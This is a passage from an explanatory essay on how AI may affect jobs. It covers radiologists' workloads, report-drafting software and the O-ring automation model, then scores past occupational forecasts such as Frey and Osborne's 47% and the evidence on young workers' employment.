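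The 36% figure is old and comes from radiologists who worked on site. Many now work from home and do little except read, which might take up 90% of their time. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist job listing analysis reveals employer patterns* reports that 49.3% of openings at groups owned by private equity firms were fully remote, compared with 12.8% at hospital systems.

| Share of time spent reading | Reading time that AI saves | Remaining time per case | Extra cases the same staff can handle |
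|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | One third | 88% | 14% |
| 36% | All | 64% | 56% |
| 90% | One third | 70% | 43% |
| 90% | All | 10% | 900% |

Even perfect software would leave the hospital radiologist with nearly two-thirds of her work. The remote radiologist would lose almost all of hers.

Whether the extra capacity reduces the number of jobs depends on how much demand grows, as with the time AI saves on visit notes. At the hospital in the first row, the number of jobs would stay the same if scans increased by 14%.

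Radiology went through a similar change in the early 2000s, when hospitals replaced film with digital images. Mousa cites a study at Vancouver General Hospital, where productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT within a year. The median wait for an X-ray report also fell, from 76 hours to 38 for patients sent home from emergency departments and from 84 to 35 for patients admitted to hospital. Between 2000 and 2008, American imaging per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60%, and Mousa reports no lay-offs of radiologists.

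If productivity rises by 27% and the number of scans by 60%, a country needs 26% more radiologist time (1.60 ÷ 1.27). If the number of CT scans also rose by 60%, the 98% productivity gain for CT would reduce the radiologist time needed for them by 19%, but CT probably grew faster than other imaging. Faster reports led doctors to use CT in new situations. Whole-body scans, for instance, went from being used in exceptional trauma cases to being common practice. These figures combine data from one Canadian hospital with American insurance data, and scanners improved over the same years, so digital images can't account for all of the growth.

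In Vancouver, time per X-ray fell by about a fifth, while waiting times fell by half or more. Even if demand was only moderately sensitive to waiting, the extra X-rays could therefore have required more labour than was saved, preserving jobs.

The number of scans has recently grown fast enough to absorb a similar gain from AI. It rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025, or about 3.5% a year. At that rate, new scans would use up a 14% gain in capacity in less than four years and a 43% gain in about ten years.

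Most radiologists have not had even the 14%. About 30% of them used AI in their routine work in 2025, according to Issue Number One, a student newsroom at the City University of New York. Andrew Moriarity, who runs a radiology practice in Michigan and considers himself an optimist about AI, told its reporter that the software adds work because he has to check its output and make more decisions. Jeff Chang, a co-founder of Rad AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the company's software, which writes the conclusions of reports, saves radiologists close to an hour a shift. That is about 12% of an eight-hour shift and one of the larger reported savings, but Chang's company sells the software.

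Imaging has grown mostly for other reasons. Older people get scans at least twice as often as the rest of the population, and the large post-war generation is now past 65. Emergency doctors also order scans to save time on examinations or protect themselves from lawsuits. The ACR describes one large emergency department where CT scans of the blood vessels for patients with headache or dizziness rose by 67% in five years, while the share of scans that found anything wrong fell.

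### The O-ring argument

The arithmetic above treats a radiologist's tasks as separate, so that saving time on one leaves more time for other cases. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) instead models jobs in which a failure at one task spoils the rest. The name refers to the O-ring, a seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. An accurate reading is of little use if the technologist scanned the wrong area or the surgeon never hears the result. The model therefore multiplies the qualities of all the tasks together to get the value of the work.

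Suppose a radiologist has three hours to plan a scan, read it and advise the surgeon, the quality of each task equals the hours she spends on it, and the total value is the three qualities multiplied together. If she spends one hour on each task, the value is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If AI takes over the reading at a quality of 0.8, she can spend an hour and a half on each of the other two tasks, and the value rises to 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.8. Using AI would raise the value even if its reading were less than half as good as hers, as long as its quality was above 0.44.

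If AI also plans the scan at a quality of 0.8, she has three hours for advising the surgeon, and the value is 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.92. If AI also advises the surgeon at that quality, the value drops to 0.8³, or about 0.51. The radiologist's last task is worth more to the hospital than any of the three was at the start, and her pay can rise with it. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores, which count tasks separately, overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other. On this view, we can infer little about radiologists' jobs from their γ score of 1.0.

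The model's weak point for radiology is its assumption that quality keeps growing with the time spent on a task. Advice given over three hours on the phone would not be three times as good as advice given over one. Gans earlier listed five roles that would remain for people, at least in the short and medium term: choosing the image, using live images during procedures, interpreting the software's output, training it on new technology, and overruling it. Radiologists keep their jobs only if they are the best people to fill those roles, and other specialists might take some of them.

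Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, adds that a firm gains most from automating the last remaining task, because it can then stop paying the worker. A job can therefore become more valuable as AI takes over its tasks, then disappear quickly. Imas also worries most about jobs with only a few core tasks, such as long-haul driving. Remote radiology fits that description better than hospital radiology does.

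Radiologists' rising pay fits the O-ring argument, but a shortage of radiologists would also raise pay. The shortage is the better explanation because AI has taken over so little of the work.

### Could the number of radiologists still fall?

Demand may not keep growing at its recent pace. The ACR cites projections that CT use will grow by 25% and MRI use by 17% by 2055. A 25% rise over 30 years is less than 1% a year, so demand would take many years to absorb a modest gain in capacity from AI. Federal forecasters expect the country to have 90% of the radiologists it needs in 2038. A 14% gain in capacity would raise that to about 102%, and a 43% gain would raise it to about 129%, a large surplus.

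These projections may be wrong in either direction. Radiology Business' *Radiologists skeptical of projections that rad shortages will persist into 2055* reports that radiologists doubt any forecast of their numbers 30 years ahead. Insurers or hospitals could also restrict scans that rarely find anything, since the ACR itself considers such scans a widespread problem.

The larger uncertainty is about software that drafts whole reports. Older products mark a spot on the image for the radiologist to examine and describe. The new ones process the entire image and write up many of the findings, so the radiologist edits a draft instead of dictating a report. Palmer reports that the FDA gave "breakthrough" status to two of them, Cognita's software and Aidoc's First Read, in the first half of 2026. Nearly 1,300 products have received this status, which gives a company more frequent contact with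 the regulator but not permission to sell. As of June 2026 the FDA had authorised neither product, though radiologists were already using both in research studies.

The most detailed results come from Aidoc, which has a financial interest in them. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) reports the company's 30 November announcement about a preliminary study of more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays. Independent specialists reviewed the reports without knowing which radiologists had used First Read.

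| Result | With First Read | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| CT reports with a clinically important discrepancy | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| Chest X-ray reports with a clinically important discrepancy | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| CT reports the reviewers agreed with | 97.0% | 94.5% |
| Chest X-ray reports the reviewers agreed with | 96.2% | 93.9% |

That is about 20 fewer important discrepancies per 1,000 CT scans. Unless Aidoc assigned the cases at random, some of the difference could come from which radiologists used the software or which scans it drafted reports for. If the gain holds up, it is a good reason to use the software. But these results measure quality, and the number of jobs depends on how much time radiologists need to do the work.

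Hong's evaluations are more independent and less favourable. Besides the trouble with measurement and location, she finds that drafts can include abnormalities that aren't there, though the models vary a lot. She also worries that radiologists will accept mediocre drafts. The companies admit that quality is hard to prove. A draft could mention any of thousands of findings, and Cognita's chief executive, Louis Blankemeier, says testing each one would be infeasible. Aidoc's chief executive, Elad Walach, says drafts bring no benefit if radiologists don't trust them or if they handle only simple cases.

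How much time a draft saves depends on whether the radiologist still looks at the whole scan. Suppose, with invented figures, that a remote radiologist spends six minutes looking at a CT scan and four dictating the report. If a good draft cuts the dictation to one minute, she can read 43% more scans, the same gain as in the earlier example. To save much more time, she has to look less carefully wherever the draft reports nothing wrong. If she spends three minutes looking and one editing, she can read two and a half times as many scans as she could without a draft, but she will miss many of the abnormalities that the software missed.

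Practices could adopt the drafts quickly once the FDA authorises them. Microsoft was due to end support for PowerScribe 360, a widely used dictation program, in summer 2026, and many practices were choosing a replacement. Some had begun asking which suppliers would be ready to offer drafts.

Radiologists may not keep the gains from AI even if their numbers don't fall. In a 2025 article that Wade excerpts, Ruthven and Agten argue that most of the gains will go to employers, software companies and private equity firms, and that higher output could lower the value of radiologists' labour. Radiologists' pay has risen so far. But the number of practices with radiologists fell by 14.7% between 2014 and 2023 as larger groups absorbed smaller ones, so more radiologists probably now work for employers, who would decide how to use the time saved.

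Hospitals might also have cheaper staff read some scans. Po-Hao Chen, a radiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, told CNN that advanced AI could tempt managers to replace a specialist radiologist with a primary care doctor. He thinks that would be wrong for most conditions radiologists look for, because much of the software's measured performance depends on an expert's review.

American law and payment rules currently limit such changes. Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, and malpractice insurers often exclude reports that software signs alone. These rules weaken a popular argument, made by Gans, that if a job as exposed as radiology is thriving, other workers can be more confident about theirs. West (2025), in *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, objects that patients may not legally use AI in place of a radiologist,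 a protection that most workers lack. For radiologists, a change in Medicare's rule would matter more than another gain in AI accuracy, because hospitals could then earn money from scans that no physician had read.

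## How reliable have forecasts for whole occupations been?

Hinton's advice covered only radiologists, but economists have published estimates for hundreds of occupations at once, and some of these are now old enough to check. The best-known ones led people to expect far more job losses than have happened so far. AI capabilities, by contrast, have mostly advanced faster than forecast.

### How to score a forecast

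To score a forecast, a researcher has to know what it predicts, by when, and what someone with no special insight would have predicted. "The United States will have fewer than 40,000 medical transcriptionists in 2035" includes a measurable event and a date, while "AI will transform nursing" has neither.

The third element, the baseline, is easy to forget. A forecasting method is useful only if it beats a simple rule, such as continuing the past trend. Anyone who predicted in 2010 that the country would have more nurses in 2025 was right, but the number had been growing for decades, so the forecast took no skill.

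The Brier score is a common measure of accuracy for forecasts that give a probability. The researcher counts the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtracts it from the probability, squares the difference, and averages the squares over all the forecasts. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 90% gets 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so one miss at that confidence adds as much to the total as 81 successes. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

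### Frey and Osborne's 47%

The most famous forecast for whole occupations is *The Future of Employment*, which the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne released in 2013. It estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation.

Frey and Osborne started with O*NET's 2010 descriptions of 702 occupations. With a group of machine learning researchers, they picked the 70 they felt surest about and labelled an occupation automatable if computers could do all of its tasks, given enough data. They labelled 37 of the 70 automatable. Of the five in health care, they gave that label only to medical transcriptionists. The other four were physicians, dentists, registered nurses and a catch-all group of other practitioners.

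They then needed a rule to extend these labels to the other 632 occupations. They believed that machines would struggle with three kinds of work, and chose nine O*NET variables to measure them:

- For perception and manipulation, they used finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces.
- For creative intelligence, they used originality and knowledge of the fine arts.
- For social intelligence, they used social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others.

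The statistical model was a Gaussian process classifier, which assumes that occupations with similar values on the nine variables have similar chances of automation. It fits a smooth surface to the 70 labels. The formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−f) converts the surface's height, f, into a probability, so a height of 0 gives 50% and a height of 2 gives 88%. Because the surface can curve, the effect of one variable can depend on the others.

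Frey and Osborne trained their model on half of the labelled occupations, had it predict the labels of the other half, and repeated this 100 times. The area under the curve averaged 0.89, meaning that the model ranked an occupation labelled 1 above one labelled 0 about 89% of the time. A simpler linear model reached 0.83. These results show that the researchers labelled occupations consistently, but not that the labels were right, because the test used no outcomes from the real economy.

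Frey and Osborne's model sometimes produced probabilities that contradicted the researchers' labels. The researchers labelled waiters 0 (not automatable), but the model gave them a 0.94 probability of automation. Surveyors were labelled 1 (automatable) and got 0.38. Frey and Osborne counted a probability above 0.7 as high risk, which covered 47% of employment. Another 19% was at medium risk and 33% at low risk. They expected office, transport and factory jobs to be automated first, followed by a slowdown until machines became more creative and socially skilled. Most health care jobs were in the low-risk group.

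Frey and Osborne gave no firm date for the 47%, writing that these jobs were potentially automatable over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They also wrote, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They left out wages, regulation and public resistance, all of which affect whether an employer automates a job that computers could do. Later writers often dropped these qualifications. *The Future of Employment Revisited* (2021), for instance, describes the finding as half of US employment being automated within 20 years.

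### Four medical occupations since 2010

The 2010 and latest job counts in this table are rounded official estimates. The last column scores each probability as if it were a forecast that employment would fall by at least a quarter by 2025.

| Occupation | Hand label | Probability | Jobs in 2010 | Jobs in 2024 or 2025 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians and surgeons | 0 | 0.0042 | 691,000 | 863,000 | 0.00002 |
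| Registered nurses | 0 | 0.009 | 2.7 million | 3.4 million | 0.0001 |
| Medical transcriptionists | 1 | 0.89 | 95,000 | 42,000 | 0.012 |
| Medical records technicians | None | 0.91 | 180,000 | About 190,000 | 0.828 |

The Brier score is the average of the last column, 0.21. Giving each of the four occupations a 10% chance would have produced the same score. Frey and Osborne were almost exactly right about three occupations, but they were confidently wrong about records technicians, and that error cancelled their advantage over the flat 10% forecast.

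Four occupations are too few to judge the forecasts by, and the scoring is somewhat unfair because Frey and Osborne were estimating what computers could do, not how many people would lose their jobs. The comparison for records technicians is also rough because the official definition of the occupation has changed. The forecast for that occupation could still come true, because medical record specialists now rank near the top of Anthropic's measure of observed exposure and the two decades Frey and Osborne mentioned don't end until 2033.

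The successful forecast for transcriptionists deserves less credit than it seems to, because the researchers labelled that occupation by hand when speech recognition was already spreading and transcriptionist employment was already falling. Some of the later fall had other causes, such as doctors typing their own notes into electronic records. The jobs site page *Career Outlook for Medical Transcriptionists* reports a 46.6% fall since 2004 but describes the figure as vacancies, so it only roughly supports the official counts.

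Frey and Osborne's forecasts were less accurate for some other health workers. They gave personal care aides, who help older and disabled people at home, a 0.74 probability of automation, and that has since been one of the fastest-growing occupations in the country. Total employment rose 19%, from about 143 million in 2010 to 170 million in 2024.

Frey and Osborne also misjudged the order in which machines would become able to do much of the work. They expected creative work to be hard to automate, so they gave writers a 0.038 probability of automation and developers of application software 0.042, but they gave roofers 0.90. In the exposure scores that Dominski and colleagues published in November 2026, software developers had one of the ten largest increases since the years before chatbots, and roofers had one of the ten smallest.

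### Rating jobs instead of occupations

In 2016, the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn published the most influential critique of the 47% estimate. They argued that machines take over tasks rather than whole occupations, and that people with the same job title do different tasks. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 0.98 probability of automation, but only about a quarter of them do the job with neither group work nor face-to-face contact.

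Arntz and colleagues used an international survey in which workers describe what they do. They estimated how Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities relate to those tasks, then calculated a separate probability for each worker. Only 9% of jobs had a probability above 0.7, both in the United States and on average across 21 rich countries.

Much of the gap between 47% and 9% arises because one method applies the 0.7 threshold to whole occupations and the other applies it to individual jobs. Frey and Osborne gave medical secretaries a probability of 0.81, so all of them count as high risk. In an invented example, 40 of every 100 medical secretaries only type and file and have a probability of 0.99, while the other 60 also deal with worried patients and have a probability of 0.69. The average is still 0.81, but the share at high risk drops from 100% to 40%. Both headline numbers are therefore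 poor measures of how much work machines can do.

The critique improves on Frey and Osborne's method because it uses information about real jobs. But it starts from their probabilities, so any mistake in the 70 labels carries over. If experts in 2013 wrongly thought machines would struggle to write, more detailed data on which workers write doesn't correct that mistake.

*Being Automated or Not?* (2022) used the same kind of labels with a different model, a neural network that links occupations through the tasks and skills they share. Its estimate of the share of occupations at risk fell between the two earlier estimates. The paper checked its scores against official projections, which are also forecasts, and found that 76% of the occupations with the largest projected declines had a risk above 50%. The exceptions included computer programmers and customer service representatives. The model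 rated both as fairly safe, but Anthropic now ranks them as the two most exposed occupations.

### Jobs that could have moved abroad

Economists had tried something similar with offshoring. In the late 2000s, Alan Blinder of Princeton University used O*NET's descriptions to score how easily a company could move each occupation abroad. Frey and Osborne describe the scores as admittedly subjective. Blinder used his own judgement because earlier attempts to rank occupations purely by formula had placed lawyers and judges among the easiest jobs to move, and data entry keyers among the hardest.

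Blinder concluded that roughly a quarter of US jobs were vulnerable to offshoring. About ten years later, another economist, Adam Ozimek, checked Blinder's list in a paper called *Overboard on Offshore Fears*. According to Anthropic's summary, employment in most of the vulnerable jobs had kept growing at a healthy rate.

Ozimek's check is evidence against reading Blinder's list as a forecast of mass job losses. It is weaker evidence that offshoring had no effect, since jobs that grew might have grown faster without it. Like Frey and Osborne, Blinder measured what employers could do, and most employers had reasons not to do it.

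### Do official projections do better?

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes ten-year projections for every occupation. It expects total employment to grow by 3.1% between 2024 and 2034, with much of the growth in health care and social assistance. Employment grew by 13% over the previous decade. These projections can be scored because they come with a number and a date.

In 2025, Maxim Massenkoff, who also worked on Anthropic's measure of observed exposure, checked the bureau's past projections. They had been right about direction but added little to what a straight line through past employment would have predicted, so an official projection mostly continues the recent trend. That is still a respectable record, since the bureau has no incentive to exaggerate and straight-line forecasts are hard to beat.

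Frey and Osborne note that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes normal technological progress and leaves out breakthroughs. Its projections would therefore be least reliable when a new technology breaks the trend, which is the case that worries people. For example, at the start of the 2010s the bureau expected modest growth in jobs for transcriptionists, but more than half of those jobs disappeared.

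The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment of transcriptionists to fall 4% by 2035, to about 40,000. Between 2010 and 2025 it fell by about 5.3% a year, and another decade at that rate would leave about 24,000. The bureau may be right if the remaining transcriptionists mostly correct drafts for clinics that still want a person to do so. But ambient scribes have spread since the earlier decline, and given Massenkoff's evidence, the trend deserves at least as much weight as the projection.

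### When researchers expected a machine surgeon

AI researchers might be better than economists at predicting when machines will be able to do a job. In a 2016 survey, machine learning researchers estimated when AI would outperform people at particular kinds of work. Their median estimates were 2024 for translating languages, 2026 for writing high-school essays, 2027 for driving a truck, 2049 for writing a bestselling book and 2053 for working as a surgeon.

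The forecast for school essays was about three years too late, since chatbots could write good ones by 2023. Nobody can judge the 2053 forecast for surgery yet. Robots can remove a rabbit's appendix with a surgeon standing by, but that doesn't settle whether 2053 is too early or too late.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 2,778 researchers nearly the same questions in the autumn of 2023. They also asked about all work at once, in two ways. The researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automatable by 2116.

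The two dates are 69 years apart, although they should be close together because an occupation consists of tasks. Perhaps people think of something a computer does when they read "task" and of a surgeon or a nurse when they read "occupation". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the risk that optimists about the field are more likely to work in it. The answers are also unstable. In the previous survey, a year earlier, the two dates were 2060 and 2164.

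These dates are therefore a poor guide to when hospitals will need fewer surgeons. The questions were also about what would be feasible, and a machine may be able to perform surgery long before regulators, insurers and patients agree to let it.

### Forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly been too slow

In the newest version of the survey of researchers, from December 2024, more than 1,000 respondents estimated when AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The median estimate was about 2054, but AI had solved one by November 2026, about 28 years earlier.

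Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, discusses this survey and scores 18 months of other forecasts, including several of his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
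| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts came closer. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

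Todd chose which forecasts to score, and a different set might look less one-sided. Some forecasts have overestimated how fast AI capabilities would improve. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked *AI 2027*, a scenario they helped to write in which AI reaches superintelligence within a few years. Measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and at about 75% by July 2026. But the scenario was among the most aggressive published forecasts, so progress at 75% of its pace was still faster than most other forecasters had predicted.

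The pattern also holds for a large panel that Todd joined in August 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI had done so by November 2026.

Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and so far they have been right.

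### How both errors can happen at once

Todd gives two reasons why his early forecasts were too slow. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he guessed that its future pace would be halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low test scores. If a score doubles every six months from 2%, the first six months add only two points. Adding two points every six months would give a forecast of 12% after two and a half years, but doubling gives 64%.

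Job forecasts fail for other reasons. Software that can write notes can reduce the number of doctors a hospital employs only if a company turns that ability into a product, the hospital buys it, doctors use it, and the time saved exceeds the extra work from growing demand. Each step takes time and reduces the effect.

A forecaster who correctly predicted that AI could write visit notes, and assumed it would halve the time spent on them, would still have overestimated the effect on doctors' jobs by a factor of about 15. Halving that time could in theory cut the doctor-hours needed by 12.5%. In the five-centre study of AI scribes, the time saved in the record system was only 2.8% of scheduled hours, and about 28% of physicians report using AI for documentation. If they all saved that much, the profession would need about 0.8% fewer hours, which is roughly two years of officially projected growth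 in doctors' jobs.

Some forecasters now expect this kind of gap. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, staff at AI companies, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. These groups expected large gains in AI's abilities by 2030 but only small falls in the share of adults who work or look for work. That share is now 62.6%, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*. The economists' median forecast for 2050 was 59.2% if AI progresses slowly and 55.0% if it progresses rapidly. The ageing population probably explains much of the fall in the slow case, and rapid progress would lower the share by about four more percentage points. The economists were very uncertain about the rapid case, with a range from 45.5% to 61.0%.

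The economists may be making the opposite mistake to Frey and Osborne's readers. The steps between a technology being able to do the work and employers cutting jobs delay job losses but don't prevent them, and several steps can finish at about the same time. Medical transcription, for example, lost more than half of its jobs over about 15 years.

### Are young workers the first to be affected?

If AI reduces demand for some kinds of work, employers may stop hiring before they dismiss people, so young workers would be affected first. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported such a pattern in records from ADP, a large payroll company. According to Anthropic's summary, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 6% to 16%, mainly because companies hired fewer of them.

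Anthropic's study found similar but weaker evidence in a government survey. Young people started jobs in the most exposed occupations at a rate 14% lower than in 2022, though the difference was barely statistically significant. The rate did not fall for workers over 25. Unemployment among young workers in exposed occupations did not rise, but people who never got a first job wouldn't be counted as unemployed in those occupations.

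The most recent US figures come from Dominski and colleagues, who compared the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2023 to see whether employment fell more in occupations whose exposure had risen more. They found no significant change for workers overall. For workers under 30, employment fell by about 8% for each additional 12 points of exposure on a 100-point scale, which is about the gap between the average office job and the average computer job. The loss was largest among young people without a college degree. Customer service representatives accounted for about a quarter of it, and computer occupations for only 2%.

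The size of the effect depends heavily on when the comparison ends. The three-year comparison ending in the last quarter of 2025 shows a fall of about 3%, and the one ending a quarter later shows about 8%. Hiring rarely changes that much in three months, so some of the difference is probably survey noise.

Other researchers doubt that AI is responsible. Dominski and colleagues cite work by Frank and others showing that the market for jobs exposed to AI began to weaken in early 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Several studies attribute the weakening to the rise of remote work. Government records in the Nordic countries show little effect on young workers, although companies there use AI too.

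Dominski and colleagues tested two of these objections. They ran the same comparison on the years before ChatGPT and found no decline among young workers in exposed occupations. They also adjusted for how much each occupation's remote work had changed, which made almost no difference. Adjusting for the amount of remote work as well removed up to half of the effect, and they don't claim to have shown that AI caused the rest.

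Earlier AI exposure scores did poorly at forecasting outcomes for whole occupations. *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (2023) compared several of them with state unemployment records by occupation from 2010 to 2020. No single score predicted unemployment or job separations. A combination of the scores did, but a combination can fit past data well without predicting new data.

Health occupations mostly don't show the decline. Their exposure rose less than that of most other work, and the number of young workers held up. The number of young nurses without a college degree increased. This complicates the national estimate, because health workers are part of the comparison group. Healthcare practitioners account for about 12% of the estimated effect on young workers, and if hospitals are hiring young nurses because the population is ageing, that part is unrelated to AI.

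Clerical work in clinics may be the exception. Secretaries and administrative assistants, a group that probably includes medical secretaries, account for 5% to 8% of the jobs lost among young workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations. The study has no separate figure for clinics, and medical secretaries use much less AI than their exposure scores predict, so their share of the loss could be small.

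Employment figures for doctors would be slow to show a fall in demand. American doctors enter the profession through training places, which hospitals plan years ahead, so trainees would keep qualifying for years after the need for them fell.
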